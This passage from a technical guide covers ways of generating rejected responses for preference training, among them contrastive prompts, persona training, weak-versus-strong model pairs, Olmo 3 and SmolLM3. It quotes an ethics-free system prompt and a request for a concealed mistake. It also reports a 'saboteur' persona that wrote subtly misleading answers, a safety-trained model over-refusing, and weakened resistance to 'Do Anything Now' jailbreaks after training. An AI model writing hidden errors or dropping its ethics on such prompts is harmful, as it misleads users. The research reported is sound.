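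Wang and colleagues also removed the plan before training. This step is necessary because the plan opens with advice on how to write a bad response, so leaving it in would label every rejected response as bad.

These results are from 2024. A current model would probably follow a request for a bad answer more closely, but it might also refuse more often. A developer should therefore repeat the measurement with the model that will write the pairs.

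Exaggeration is harder to count. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting three small instruction-tuned models to adopt 11 personas, such as sarcastic or over-apologetic, with training the models to adopt them. An AI judge found the trained model more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 57% for Gemma 3 4B. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma overacted less when prompted, which would explain its closer result. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen responses for training, so it may have favored the trained models' style.

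A new persona also doesn't necessarily change what the model is willing to do. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused, and so did the versions trained to be sarcastic, casual, caring, protective or poetic, each in its own style. A prompt that asks for an unpleasant assistant may likewise produce a refusal written in an unpleasant tone.

### Four ways to write the prompts

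A developer can add an unusual instruction to the prompts for both responses in a pair or for only one. The table gives an example of each design. "None" means that the model sees only the user's prompt.

| Design | Instruction for the chosen response | Instruction for the rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed system prompts | "follow strict ethical guidelines and safety protocols in all interactions" | "able to generate any kind of content, irrespective of ethical or moral considerations" |
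| Bad prompt only | none | "Answer with one mistake that a hurried expert might make. Don't mention the mistake." |
| Good prompt only | "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" | none |
| Altered question | none | "generate a modified instruction that is highly relevant but not semantically identical", then answer it well |

The opposed prompts come from Liu and colleagues, the playful persona from Maiya and colleagues, and the altered question from *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024). The request for a hurried expert's mistake is an invented example.

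### Opposed system prompts

Liu and colleagues' method, direct large model alignment (DLMA), combines opposed prompts with the likelihood score $R$, which affects how much each pair counts. The generators were Llama 2 models instruction-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, not the safety-trained chat versions, so refusals were less of a problem than they would be with a commercial assistant.

Four of their published pairs show what the score detects. The starting weights follow from their settings, and an ordinary DPO pair would start with a weight of 0.5.

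| User's question | Reply to the positive prompt | Reply to the negative prompt | $R$ | Starting weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest way to make someone cry | Say you never loved them | Cut onions | −6.0 | 0.23 |
| How to run a real estate scam | How scammers work and how to avoid them | Steps for running the scam | 6.5 | 0.79 |
| How to break up a marriage | A divorce lawyer or counseling | Rumors and anonymous letters | 29.9 | over 0.99 |
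| How to embarrass someone in return | See a mental health professional | Stage a public humiliation | 50.2 | over 0.99 |

The onion pair is inverted, and its negative score rightly reduces its influence. The two highest scores belong to clear contrasts, but they may partly reflect wording leaked from the negative prompt in the table of designs. The reply about the marriage includes "I am able to generate content", and the reply about embarrassment begins "By generating content". Since $R$ compares a response's likelihood under the two prompts, repeating the negative prompt's wording raises the score even when it makes the answer no worse. DLMA would then give the most weight to pairs that are easy to tell apart by a stock phrase. Searching the rejected responses for the prompt's own words would catch many of these cases.

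With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7B student trained with DLMA beat one trained with RLCD 43% to 25% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 39% to 21% on helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it also beat a student trained by DPO on the dataset's human labels, 45% to 34%. It beat the original model running with the positive prompt 47% to 18%, so training on the pairs improved responses more than the prompt alone did.

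Liu and colleagues argue that DLMA should also work on models that have already had safety training, because the chosen response only has to be safer than the rejected one. They tested this by repeating the procedure with each newly trained model as the generator.

| GPT-4's comparison (win / loss / tie) | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic harmlessness prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First round against the original model | 55% / 8% / 37% | 58% / 19% / 23% |
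| Second round against the first | 33% / 23% / 44% | 35% / 29% / 36% |
| Third round against the second | 21% / 18% / 61% | 17% / 14% / 69% |

The lead on PKU-SafeRLHF shrank from 47 points to 10 and then to 3, so opposed safety prompts helped much less when the generator was already fairly safe. The student may have had little left to improve, or the safer generator may have written less harmful negatives. Liu and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

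*PopAlign* also uses an instruction for both the chosen and the rejected response in its three prompt-based methods. On general benchmarks, pairs built with RLCD's labels raised Yi-6B-Chat from 11.8 to 16.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures wins against a reference model. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed (6.0 to 6.1), and its Arena-Hard score fell slightly (4.1 to 3.9). The mixture of all six methods scored 19.0, 6.6 and 5.5 on these benchmarks. It had six pairs per user prompt, compared with one for RLCD, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Among the individual methods, planning gave the most even gains and was the best for helpfulness.

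### A bad prompt for the rejected side only

In this method, the model writes the chosen response normally and gets a special instruction only for the rejected one. This halves the prompt-writing and avoids unnatural chosen responses. If the student writes both responses, the chosen one is also fully on-policy.

The drawback is that the chosen response is no better than what the student already produces, so the student can learn only to avoid the mistake in the rejected response. If it never makes that mistake, it has little to learn. The design makes most sense when the developer can name the mistake and check that the student sometimes makes it.

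Direct tests of this design are scarce, but *Open Character Training* offers some evidence that a recent model can write plausible bad answers when asked. One of its personas is a saboteur whose advice, while "superficially plausible or helpful, may ultimately mislead". GLM 4.5 Air wrote many subtly wrong answers to ordinary questions in this persona. Maiya and colleagues marked these answers as *chosen* to see whether a student model would take on the persona. After the full training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 59.2% to 41.9% on the science questions of ARC Challenge. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed on MMLU but fell from 54.7% to 35.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

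The errors were therefore real enough for students to pick up. A developer could instead use such answers as rejected responses. A detailed description of a character may also work better than the words "bad response", because it specifies how the answer should be bad and that the fault should stay hidden. These experiments didn't compare the two kinds of prompt directly, though.

### A good prompt for the chosen side only

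If the developer prompts for the desired trait only in the chosen response, the rejected response is the model's ordinary answer, which is worse only because it lacks that trait. The model is never asked for a bad answer, so there is no such request for it to refuse or to follow by exaggerating the flaws.

Maiya and colleagues used this design to give assistants a character. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, and the student answered the same prompt without it. The teacher's answer served as the chosen response and the student's as the rejected one. The prompts came from LIMA, a general instruction dataset, and from a new set written to bring out each statement in the constitution.

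This comparison changes the model as well as the prompt. A humorous answer from GLM 4.5 Air differs from a plain answer by Llama 3.1 8B in vocabulary, formatting and knowledge as well as humor. DPO pushes the student toward the GLM answer in all of these respects. Having the student write both answers would remove most of the unintended differences, although a small student may play the persona less well.

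An ordinary answer is often correct and useful, so making it less likely with DPO can also weaken the student's good habits. Maiya and colleagues added two terms to the loss that help with this. One directly rewards the likelihood of the chosen response, so lowering the likelihood of the rejected one isn't enough to minimize the loss. The other penalizes divergence from the reference policy at each token. They report little or no loss of capability except where the persona required it, and most of the scores support this. But Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to about 47% with both benevolent personas they tested, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points.

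Training on the pairs also left the new character somewhat fragile. Maiya and colleagues had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and asked the trained model to continue. A classifier then predicted the persona from the continuation. After DPO alone, its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Further fine-tuning on text in which each model described itself or talked to itself in character raised them to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

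Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, prompted their model for better answers to use in safety training. The model, Index-1.9B from the Chinese video company Bilibili, sometimes answered unsafe requests, and these answers became the rejected responses. They tried two sources for the chosen responses, refusals written by people and the same model's answers when a system prompt told it to refuse.

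Li and colleagues preferred the model's own refusals to human-written ones, which had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned the text low probability. They report that training toward the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. The self-generated refusals avoided both problems. They give no refusal rates or perplexities for either version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

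The result is mathematically plausible. If a model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's own score is $1-p$, which is 0.99 for a token at 1% and 0.1 for a token at 90%. Surprising text contains many unlikely tokens, so it produces larger gradients and can disturb more of what the model has learned.

The wording of the refusal may matter too. In the human-written refusal to a question about creating a computer virus, the assistant says only that it can't answer for now and invites another question. That reply would suit any request, so making it more likely on unsafe prompts could easily make it more likely on safe ones. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses, which ties it to the request.

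### A good answer to a slightly different question

The fourth design changes the question instead of asking for a bad answer. Suppose the user wants the sum of the first 20 odd numbers, which is 400. The model instead answers a question about the sum of the first 20 even numbers and correctly gets 420. As a reply to the original question, this answer is fluent and confident but wrong.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used this method to train a judge that compares answers, so their results don't show how well it would work for a DPO student. A Mixtral instruction-tuned model answered 20,582 reasoning prompts from real users. The model was then given each user's question with its own answer, and asked to write a related question and a good answer to it. The answer to the original question became the chosen response, and the answer to the related question became the rejected response.

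Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge on written judgments of these pairs. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgments and kept one that favored the chosen response, or discarded the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned the original model on the kept judgments and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round of judgments.

This filter is lenient. Even if the judge favored the chosen response only 10% of the time, the pair would pass with probability $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or 79%. The filter removes pairs where the judge consistently favors the rejected response, but keeps most of the doubtful ones. It can also remove correctly labeled pairs that are too hard for the judge.

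The accuracy of the judge on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers, rose over five rounds.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| After one round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| After five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Trained on human-labeled data instead | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

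Much of the improvement came in Chat Hard, which includes many pairs whose worse answer responds to a slightly different instruction. The training pairs have the same structure, so this category probably overstates the method's benefit. The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on HelpSteer2, another set of human-rated responses, rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge trained on human-labeled data was clearly better at reasoning.

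The more the question is altered, the easier it is to tell the two responses apart. If the new question is too close to the original, one answer may suit both, which makes the label meaningless. If it is too different, the rejected response is obviously off topic. The rejected responses also share one broad kind of fault, which is missing what the user asked, so the method is well suited to teaching careful reading but poorly suited to addressing faults such as flattery or bad reasoning.

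### Varying the strength of a prompt

The simplest way to make a rejected response less bad is to change the wording of the prompt, for instance by asking for one small omission instead of a bad answer. A developer can also request a particular grade, change the number of bad examples or add a planning step. These choices matter, as *PopAlign* reports that the chosen response beat the rejected one far more often with planning than with a label. But its results compare different kinds of prompt and only count wins, so they can't show that quality falls steadily as one kind of prompt gets stronger.

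Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, offer a numerical control. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. PREADD computes the logits twice, once for the plain prompt and once with an added prefix that describes some attribute, and combines them linearly. The combination can be written as

$$
z = z_{\text{plain}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{prefix}} - z_{\text{plain}}).
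$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model follows the plain prompt, and at $\alpha = 1$ it follows the prompt with the prefix. Values in between weaken the prefix's effect, values above 1 exaggerate it, and negative values push the text away from what the prefix asks for. To generate mild negatives, a developer could use a prefix asking for an unhelpful answer and set $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This requires two passes through the model for every token and access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

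Pei and colleagues tested PREADD on reducing toxicity, reducing gender bias and controlling sentiment. It beat both ordinary prompting and a method that relies on a separate model, by a relative margin of at least 12% on each task's main measure. These results are good evidence that the control works in both directions, but they don't establish that an answer's overall quality would fall smoothly as $\alpha$ rises.

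Even if average quality did change smoothly, individual responses might not. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the time at one setting and 30% at another. Each response is still either a refusal or an answer. Many faults work like this, because the first few words commit the model to one kind of reply.

Activation steering has a similar problem. It adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to bring out a trait, and Maiya and colleagues found its intensity difficult to tune. One steered model, meant to be sarcastic about vaccines, produced a barely readable rant that mixed capital letters with a very long string of hyphenated words.

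The best evidence for graded quality comes from sorting responses after the model has written them. Liu and colleagues grouped their pairs by $R$ and asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the win rate of the response to the positive prompt rose with $R$, from 35% when $R$ was between 0 and 10 to 80% when it was above 30. A similar trend appeared when both responses came from the same prompt. So a developer who wants moderately bad answers could sample from several prompts and keep the pairs with mid-range $R$ scores, provided the same model writes the responses and computes the scores.

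## Rejected responses from a smaller model

A smaller model can supply the rejected response by answering the user's prompt normally. Because it is not told to write a flawed response, it cannot refuse that instruction, mention it or exaggerate the flaw, which avoids most of the problems with contrastive prompts. However, the developer no longer controls which mistakes the rejected response contains, and sometimes it contains none.

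### The procedure

1. Fix a set of prompts, often the ones from SFT or a similar mixture.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from the larger model.
3. Sample one response to the same prompt from the smaller model.
4. Mark the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without scoring either.
5. Train the student on the pairs, usually with DPO.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure most thoroughly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and their published pairs give a good idea of what it produces. In one, a girl brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide, on a day when three students are out sick. Qwen 2.5 3B subtracts 26 people from 30 cupcakes and correctly gets 4. Qwen 2.5 1.5B does nearly the same calculation but forgets the two adults and gets 6. It would be hard to write a prompt that reliably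 produced such a natural mistake. But the rejected answer also opens with a numbered plan that the chosen one lacks, and DPO trains on that difference too.

Other pairs are less clear-cut. Both models correctly reply "Yes" when asked to check an answer to a commonsense question, and the 3B model adds an explanation. On a question about when humans first settled, the 3B model gives much more detail but lists the Levant as the first settlement in Europe. Training on that pair makes both the detail and the geographical error more likely.

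The idea goes back to 2023, when Kim and colleagues introduced ALMoST. They ranked answers from LLaMA models on the assumption that larger models with more worked examples in the prompt write better ones, and used the ranking to train a reward model. Later that year, in work on contrastive post-training, Xu and colleagues paired answers from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT and trained on the pairs with DPO, starting with the easier ones. Intel's Orca DPO dataset uses answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the chosen responses and answers from Llama 2 13B as the rejected ones. In both DPO datasets, the chosen responses came from much stronger models than the ones being trained, so those responses could have accounted for any improvement.

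### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues asked whether the pairs would still work if the chosen answers were no better than what the student could already write. They call the quality gap the delta. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer cares about. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, that have two properties:

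- The chosen response is no better than the student's current ability, so SFT on it hurts the student or at best does nothing.
- Preference training on the pair raises the student above the quality of the chosen response.

This only claims that such pairs exist. A developer also needs to know how common they are, which is harder to establish.

The hypothesis came from a pilot experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. Geng and colleagues removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The remaining answers came from models such as Vicuna-33B and Llama 2 70B, all rated below the two students. They trained each student either by SFT on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

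| Student | Before training | SFT on the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The 8B student's score fell by almost 8 points when it was trained to imitate the older models, but rose by 0.6 when it was trained to prefer their better answers to their worse ones. GPT-4 labeled these pairs, so this experiment did not yet test labeling them by model size.

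### Three bold sections over two

The next experiment replaced quality with a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. Geng and colleagues took prompts from an SFT dataset and added a request for bolded sections. They had Llama 3.2 3B Instruct write responses with an exact number of sections, checked the counts automatically, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 sections per response.

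| Training | Sections per response afterward |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section responses lowered the model's section count toward three. DPO with the same responses as chosen and two-section responses as rejected raised it to 81. Two control runs rule out DPO inflating headings by itself, since the count fell when the labels were reversed and hardly changed when both responses in each pair had three sections.

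The figure of 81 also shows that training on these pairs can push a trait too far. In a published example, the trained model puts nearly every word in its own pair of bold markers, which makes the response unreadable. The pairs train the model to write more sections but don't show it where to stop. Length, hedging and enthusiasm can all grow in the same way. Real quality is less likely to, because a response can't become more correct without limit. The SFT run on nine-section responses also overshot its target, so some of the excess may come from a few extreme responses that raise the average.

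### An 8B model against its smaller sibling

A heading count is a poor measure of general quality, so Geng and colleagues next trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The 50,000 prompts came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Both models answered by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The chosen response was therefore what the 8B model would have written without further training, so only the rejected response could add information.

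| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average over 8 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The improvement of 0.4 points is small. Scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, but about half of the net gain came from one of them, IFEval, which tests precise instructions such as word limits. Geng and colleagues chose the training settings by the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so that score is not an independent test. The result is more convincing because the reversed run, which used the same texts with the labels swapped, ended 1.1 points below the correctly labeled run.

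This is the paper's cleanest experiment for someone deciding whether to generate rejected responses, because it isolates what a smaller model's answers contribute. They contributed something, but much less than the main result might suggest.

### Matching data made with GPT-4o

Geng and colleagues' main result uses the 8B version of Tülu 3. Its developers had collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but replaced the scored answers with pairs from two small models. One model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 264,806 pairs. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the responses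 took about 6% of the original computation.

The table gives averages over 11 general benchmarks, with a separate average over six safety tests in the last column.

| Preference data | Chosen model's average | Rejected model's average | Student's average | Student's safety average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
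| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | – | 63.0 | 87.3 |

The cheap Qwen pairs did as well as the expensive ones. The 0.4-point lead means little, because the score of 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds, a practice borrowed from the Tülu 3 developers. Even pairs from Qwen 1.5B, which scored 11 points below the student, improved the student's score by 2.1 points.

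Two models with similar averages can have very different strengths, though, and Qwen 2.5 3B was far better than the student at some things.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Student before | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
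| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

The gain on MATH doesn't support the hypothesis, because the chosen responses came from a model with twice the student's score. The last four rows are the fairest test, because the student started ahead in them. It improved a lot on IFEval and by 0.2 to 2.1 points on the others. The student also finished well above Qwen on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, where the two had started fairly close together. The student trained on Llama pairs gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, although Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the student at first. So a student can learn to outperform the model that wrote its chosen responses, but the size of the effect varies a lot by skill.

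The recipe also raised the average of another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0. Training on its developers' own preference data gave 54.8. With SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT reached 62.4. Relabeling the pairs with GPT-4o, which agreed with the size label on 80.5% of them, gave 62.9.

Geng and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 5 and 10, but these can't be copied directly into ordinary DPO because their version divides each log-probability by the length of the response. For a response of 700 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 acts roughly like 0.007 in the ordinary formula. Easy pairs would then keep a substantial weight for much longer than they did in Cai and colleagues' runs at 0.1, which may partly explain why such pairs were still useful over a whole pass.

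### Where the larger model is the worse one

The safety scores fell with every dataset, mostly because of weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Geng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen 3B pairs did the most damage because labeling by size favored the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 49.0 against a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, while the 1.5B model scored 77.7. The student's score on these prompts dropped from 87.7 to 62.3.

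This shows how the generator-level gap, the difference in average ability between the two sources, can mislead. A model can be better on average but worse on the one quality a developer cares about, and the labeling errors are then systematic rather than random.

An inverted gap can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.2 3B resisted the same jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B (95.0 to 87.0), but the student trained on their responses still fell to 73.0. When it was trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs, its score fell to 68.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all the datasets shared, are responsible. If few of them are jailbreak attempts, the pairs may contain little that teaches resistance, whichever model wrote the responses. A developer who depends on the student's safety training should test the student's safety again after DPO, even if the pairs are unrelated to safety.

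### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. A hidden unit vector $\theta^*$ determines the right label, which is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The student $\theta_0$ and the two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, are also vectors. A model's accuracy depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle with $\theta^*$:

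$$
\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}.
$$

For each input, the better teacher's label $y_c$ is the chosen one and the worse teacher's label $y_r$ the rejected one. The student minimizes $-(\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x))$, which is like the DPO loss without the sigmoid and the reference policy. For a single pair the gradient comes out as $-(y_c - y_r)\,x$. It is zero whenever the teachers agree, so only disagreements teach the student anything. On average over all inputs, training moves the student in the direction

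$$
v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.
$$

Errors that the two teachers have in common cancel in this subtraction. Because the better teacher lies closer to $\theta^*$, what remains always points partly toward $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the errors they don't share, which do harm if they add to the student's existing errors. The first steps of training improve the student exactly when

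$$
\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0,
$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines for the student and the two teachers. The vector $e_0$ is the error part of the student, meaning the part of its unit vector at right angles to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the same part of $v$. If $\kappa$ is positive and $d$ is large enough, the theorem guarantees, with high probability, an improvement on the order of $\kappa^2$ for a suitable learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

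Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.8 and its two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. Their accuracies are about 80%, 67% and 60%, so both teachers are worse than the student. The useful signal is $(0.5 - 0.3)(1 - 0.64) = 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$. For $\kappa$ to be positive, $0.8\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$ must be less than 0.072, so the inner product must be below 0.09.

Whether it does depends on how closely each teacher's errors resemble the student's. Let $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ be the cosines between the student's error part and those of the better and worse teacher. With the numbers above,

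$$
\langle e_0, e_v\rangle \approx 0.52\,\rho_c - 0.57\,\rho_r .
$$

If the teachers are drawn at random in a space with many dimensions, both cosines are close to zero and the condition holds easily. Geng and colleagues' bound implies that about 3,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of random teacher pairs to meet the condition in this example.

Unlike random draws, real language models tend to share misconceptions, because they learn from overlapping web text and often from each other's outputs. This does no harm if both teachers share the student's errors equally. At $\rho_c = \rho_r = 0.4$, the inner product is about −0.02. But at $\rho_c = 0.4$ and $\rho_r = 0.2$ it is 0.093, just over the limit, and the first training step makes the student worse. For example, a 3B model may repeat the same popular myth as an 8B student, while a 0.5B model wanders off topic before it gets that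 far. Preferring the 3B model's answer then strengthens the myth. If instead the rejected model shares the student's errors and the chosen model doesn't, the inner product turns negative and adds to the signal. This is a theoretical argument for using rejected responses that resemble the student's own mistakes.

Correlation between the two teachers has a different effect, shown in the next table. The three models' accuracies are held fixed, and neither teacher's errors are assumed to resemble the student's. The entries come from the same equations, with training stopped at the best moment.

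| Cosine between the two teachers' errors | Inverted pairs, as a share of disagreements | Student's best accuracy (79.5% before training) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42% | 79.6% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 80.4% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 84.2% |

With unrelated teachers, 42% of the informative pairs are inverted, and the student still improves, but by only a tenth of a point. Training for about twice the best length removes that gain. Teachers that make nearly the same errors help far more, because most of those errors cancel and the better teacher's advantage makes up more of what remains. This is a reason to take both models from one family, as Geng and colleagues did, though they did not compare this with mixing families.

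The model is highly simplified. Its loss is linear, so pairs never lose weight as they do in DPO, and it treats quality as one-dimensional. It explains how a weak pair can improve a stronger student, but whether a given pair of language models will do so depends on error correlations that are hard to measure in advance.

### Olmo 3

Ai2 adopted the recipe in late 2025 for its open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two preference datasets, Dolci Think DPO for the versions that reason at length before answering and Dolci Instruct DPO for those that answer directly. This was a test of the recipe at a much larger scale, but not an independent endorsement, because some of Geng's co-authors also work at Ai2.

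For Dolci Think DPO, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, both with reasoning switched on. The developers used this pairing because their earlier method, in which a judge ranks answers from many different models, needs a varied pool, and few open models published their reasoning at the time. They filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and for text in which a model identified itself as another company's product. They left the rejected responses unfiltered because they thought an incorrect one might still provide a useful contrast.

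| Source of the prompts | Dolci Think DPO | Dolci Instruct DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat and precise instructions | 65,314 | 72,465 |
| Math | 19,370 | 27,089 |
| Coding | 23,384 | 41,647 |
| Science | 21,276 | 35,008 |
| Safety | 11,881 | 26,671 |
| Multilingual | 4,078 | 6,523 |
| Synthetic multi-turn conversations | – | 10,000 |
| Tables and older language tasks | 20,830 | 17,338 |
| UltraFeedback and DaringAnteater | 33,867 | 23,181 |
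| Total | 200,000 | 259,922 |

An experiment on a development version of the 7B reasoning model compared DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen responses. The table lists four of the ten benchmarks included in the average.

| Model or training | Average | AIME 2025 (math) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
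| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 | 55.8 |
| Student before training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 76.1 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

SFT lowered all ten scores, and DPO raised seven of them. Ai2's developers think SFT failed because the student had already learned from better examples than Qwen3 32B could provide. They may be right, but Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the student, whereas the delta learning hypothesis concerns chosen responses from a model no stronger than the student. Olmo 3 is better evidence that DPO can use a strong model's answers to improve a student after imitating them has stopped working.

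A wide gap between the generators on a skill doesn't guarantee that the student will improve at that skill. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3 32B scored 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B, but the student's score still fell by 4.5 points. The responses in the pairs may not show the difference in that skill, or the student may learn other differences between them instead.

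The gains also remained after the next stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. In a single run of each variant, the 7B model averaged 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 74.1 when DPO came in between.

Dolci Instruct DPO combines size-labeled pairs from the same two Qwen models, now without reasoning, with pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. When the developers first upgraded both the judge and the models that wrote the answers, the judged pairs were no better than their old dataset and sometimes worse. They suspect that the answers had all become so good that the chosen one hardly differed from the rejected one. They fixed this by including an answer from weaker models in every set and using the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. The two kinds of pair improved different skills, and the combination worked better than either alone.

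In the multi-turn data, the chosen and rejected conversations are identical up to the last reply. A pair of models, either GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or the two Qwen models, wrote the two final replies. Limiting the difference to one reply avoids pairs in which one model was better early and worse later.

The larger Qwen model also tended to write longer answers, and students trained on the pairs became wordy. The developers therefore kept only chat and multi-turn pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on math benchmarks somewhat, but the developers preferred using the resulting model, and later reinforcement learning worked better from it. In Geng and colleagues' data, by contrast, the rejected responses were longer. Those from Qwen 2.5 0.5B averaged 1,318 tokens, compared with 777 for the chosen responses, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves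 until they hit the length limit. Since either side can be longer, developers have to measure the lengths in their own data.

Performance on each type of task peaked at a different number of preference pairs and then declined, so the developers tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. They also found that adding coding prompts lowered the coding scores, so choosing prompts from a domain evidently isn't enough to create a useful contrast in that domain.

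### SmolLM3 and later use

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* announces a 3B model, released in 2025, that can answer with or without visible reasoning. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of the company's training guide, names the same two generators as Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B for preferred responses and Qwen3 0.6B for rejected ones. The summary also mentions a reward model that scores several candidates per prompt, so the labels may not have depended on model size alone. Slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 as converging on similar preference data.

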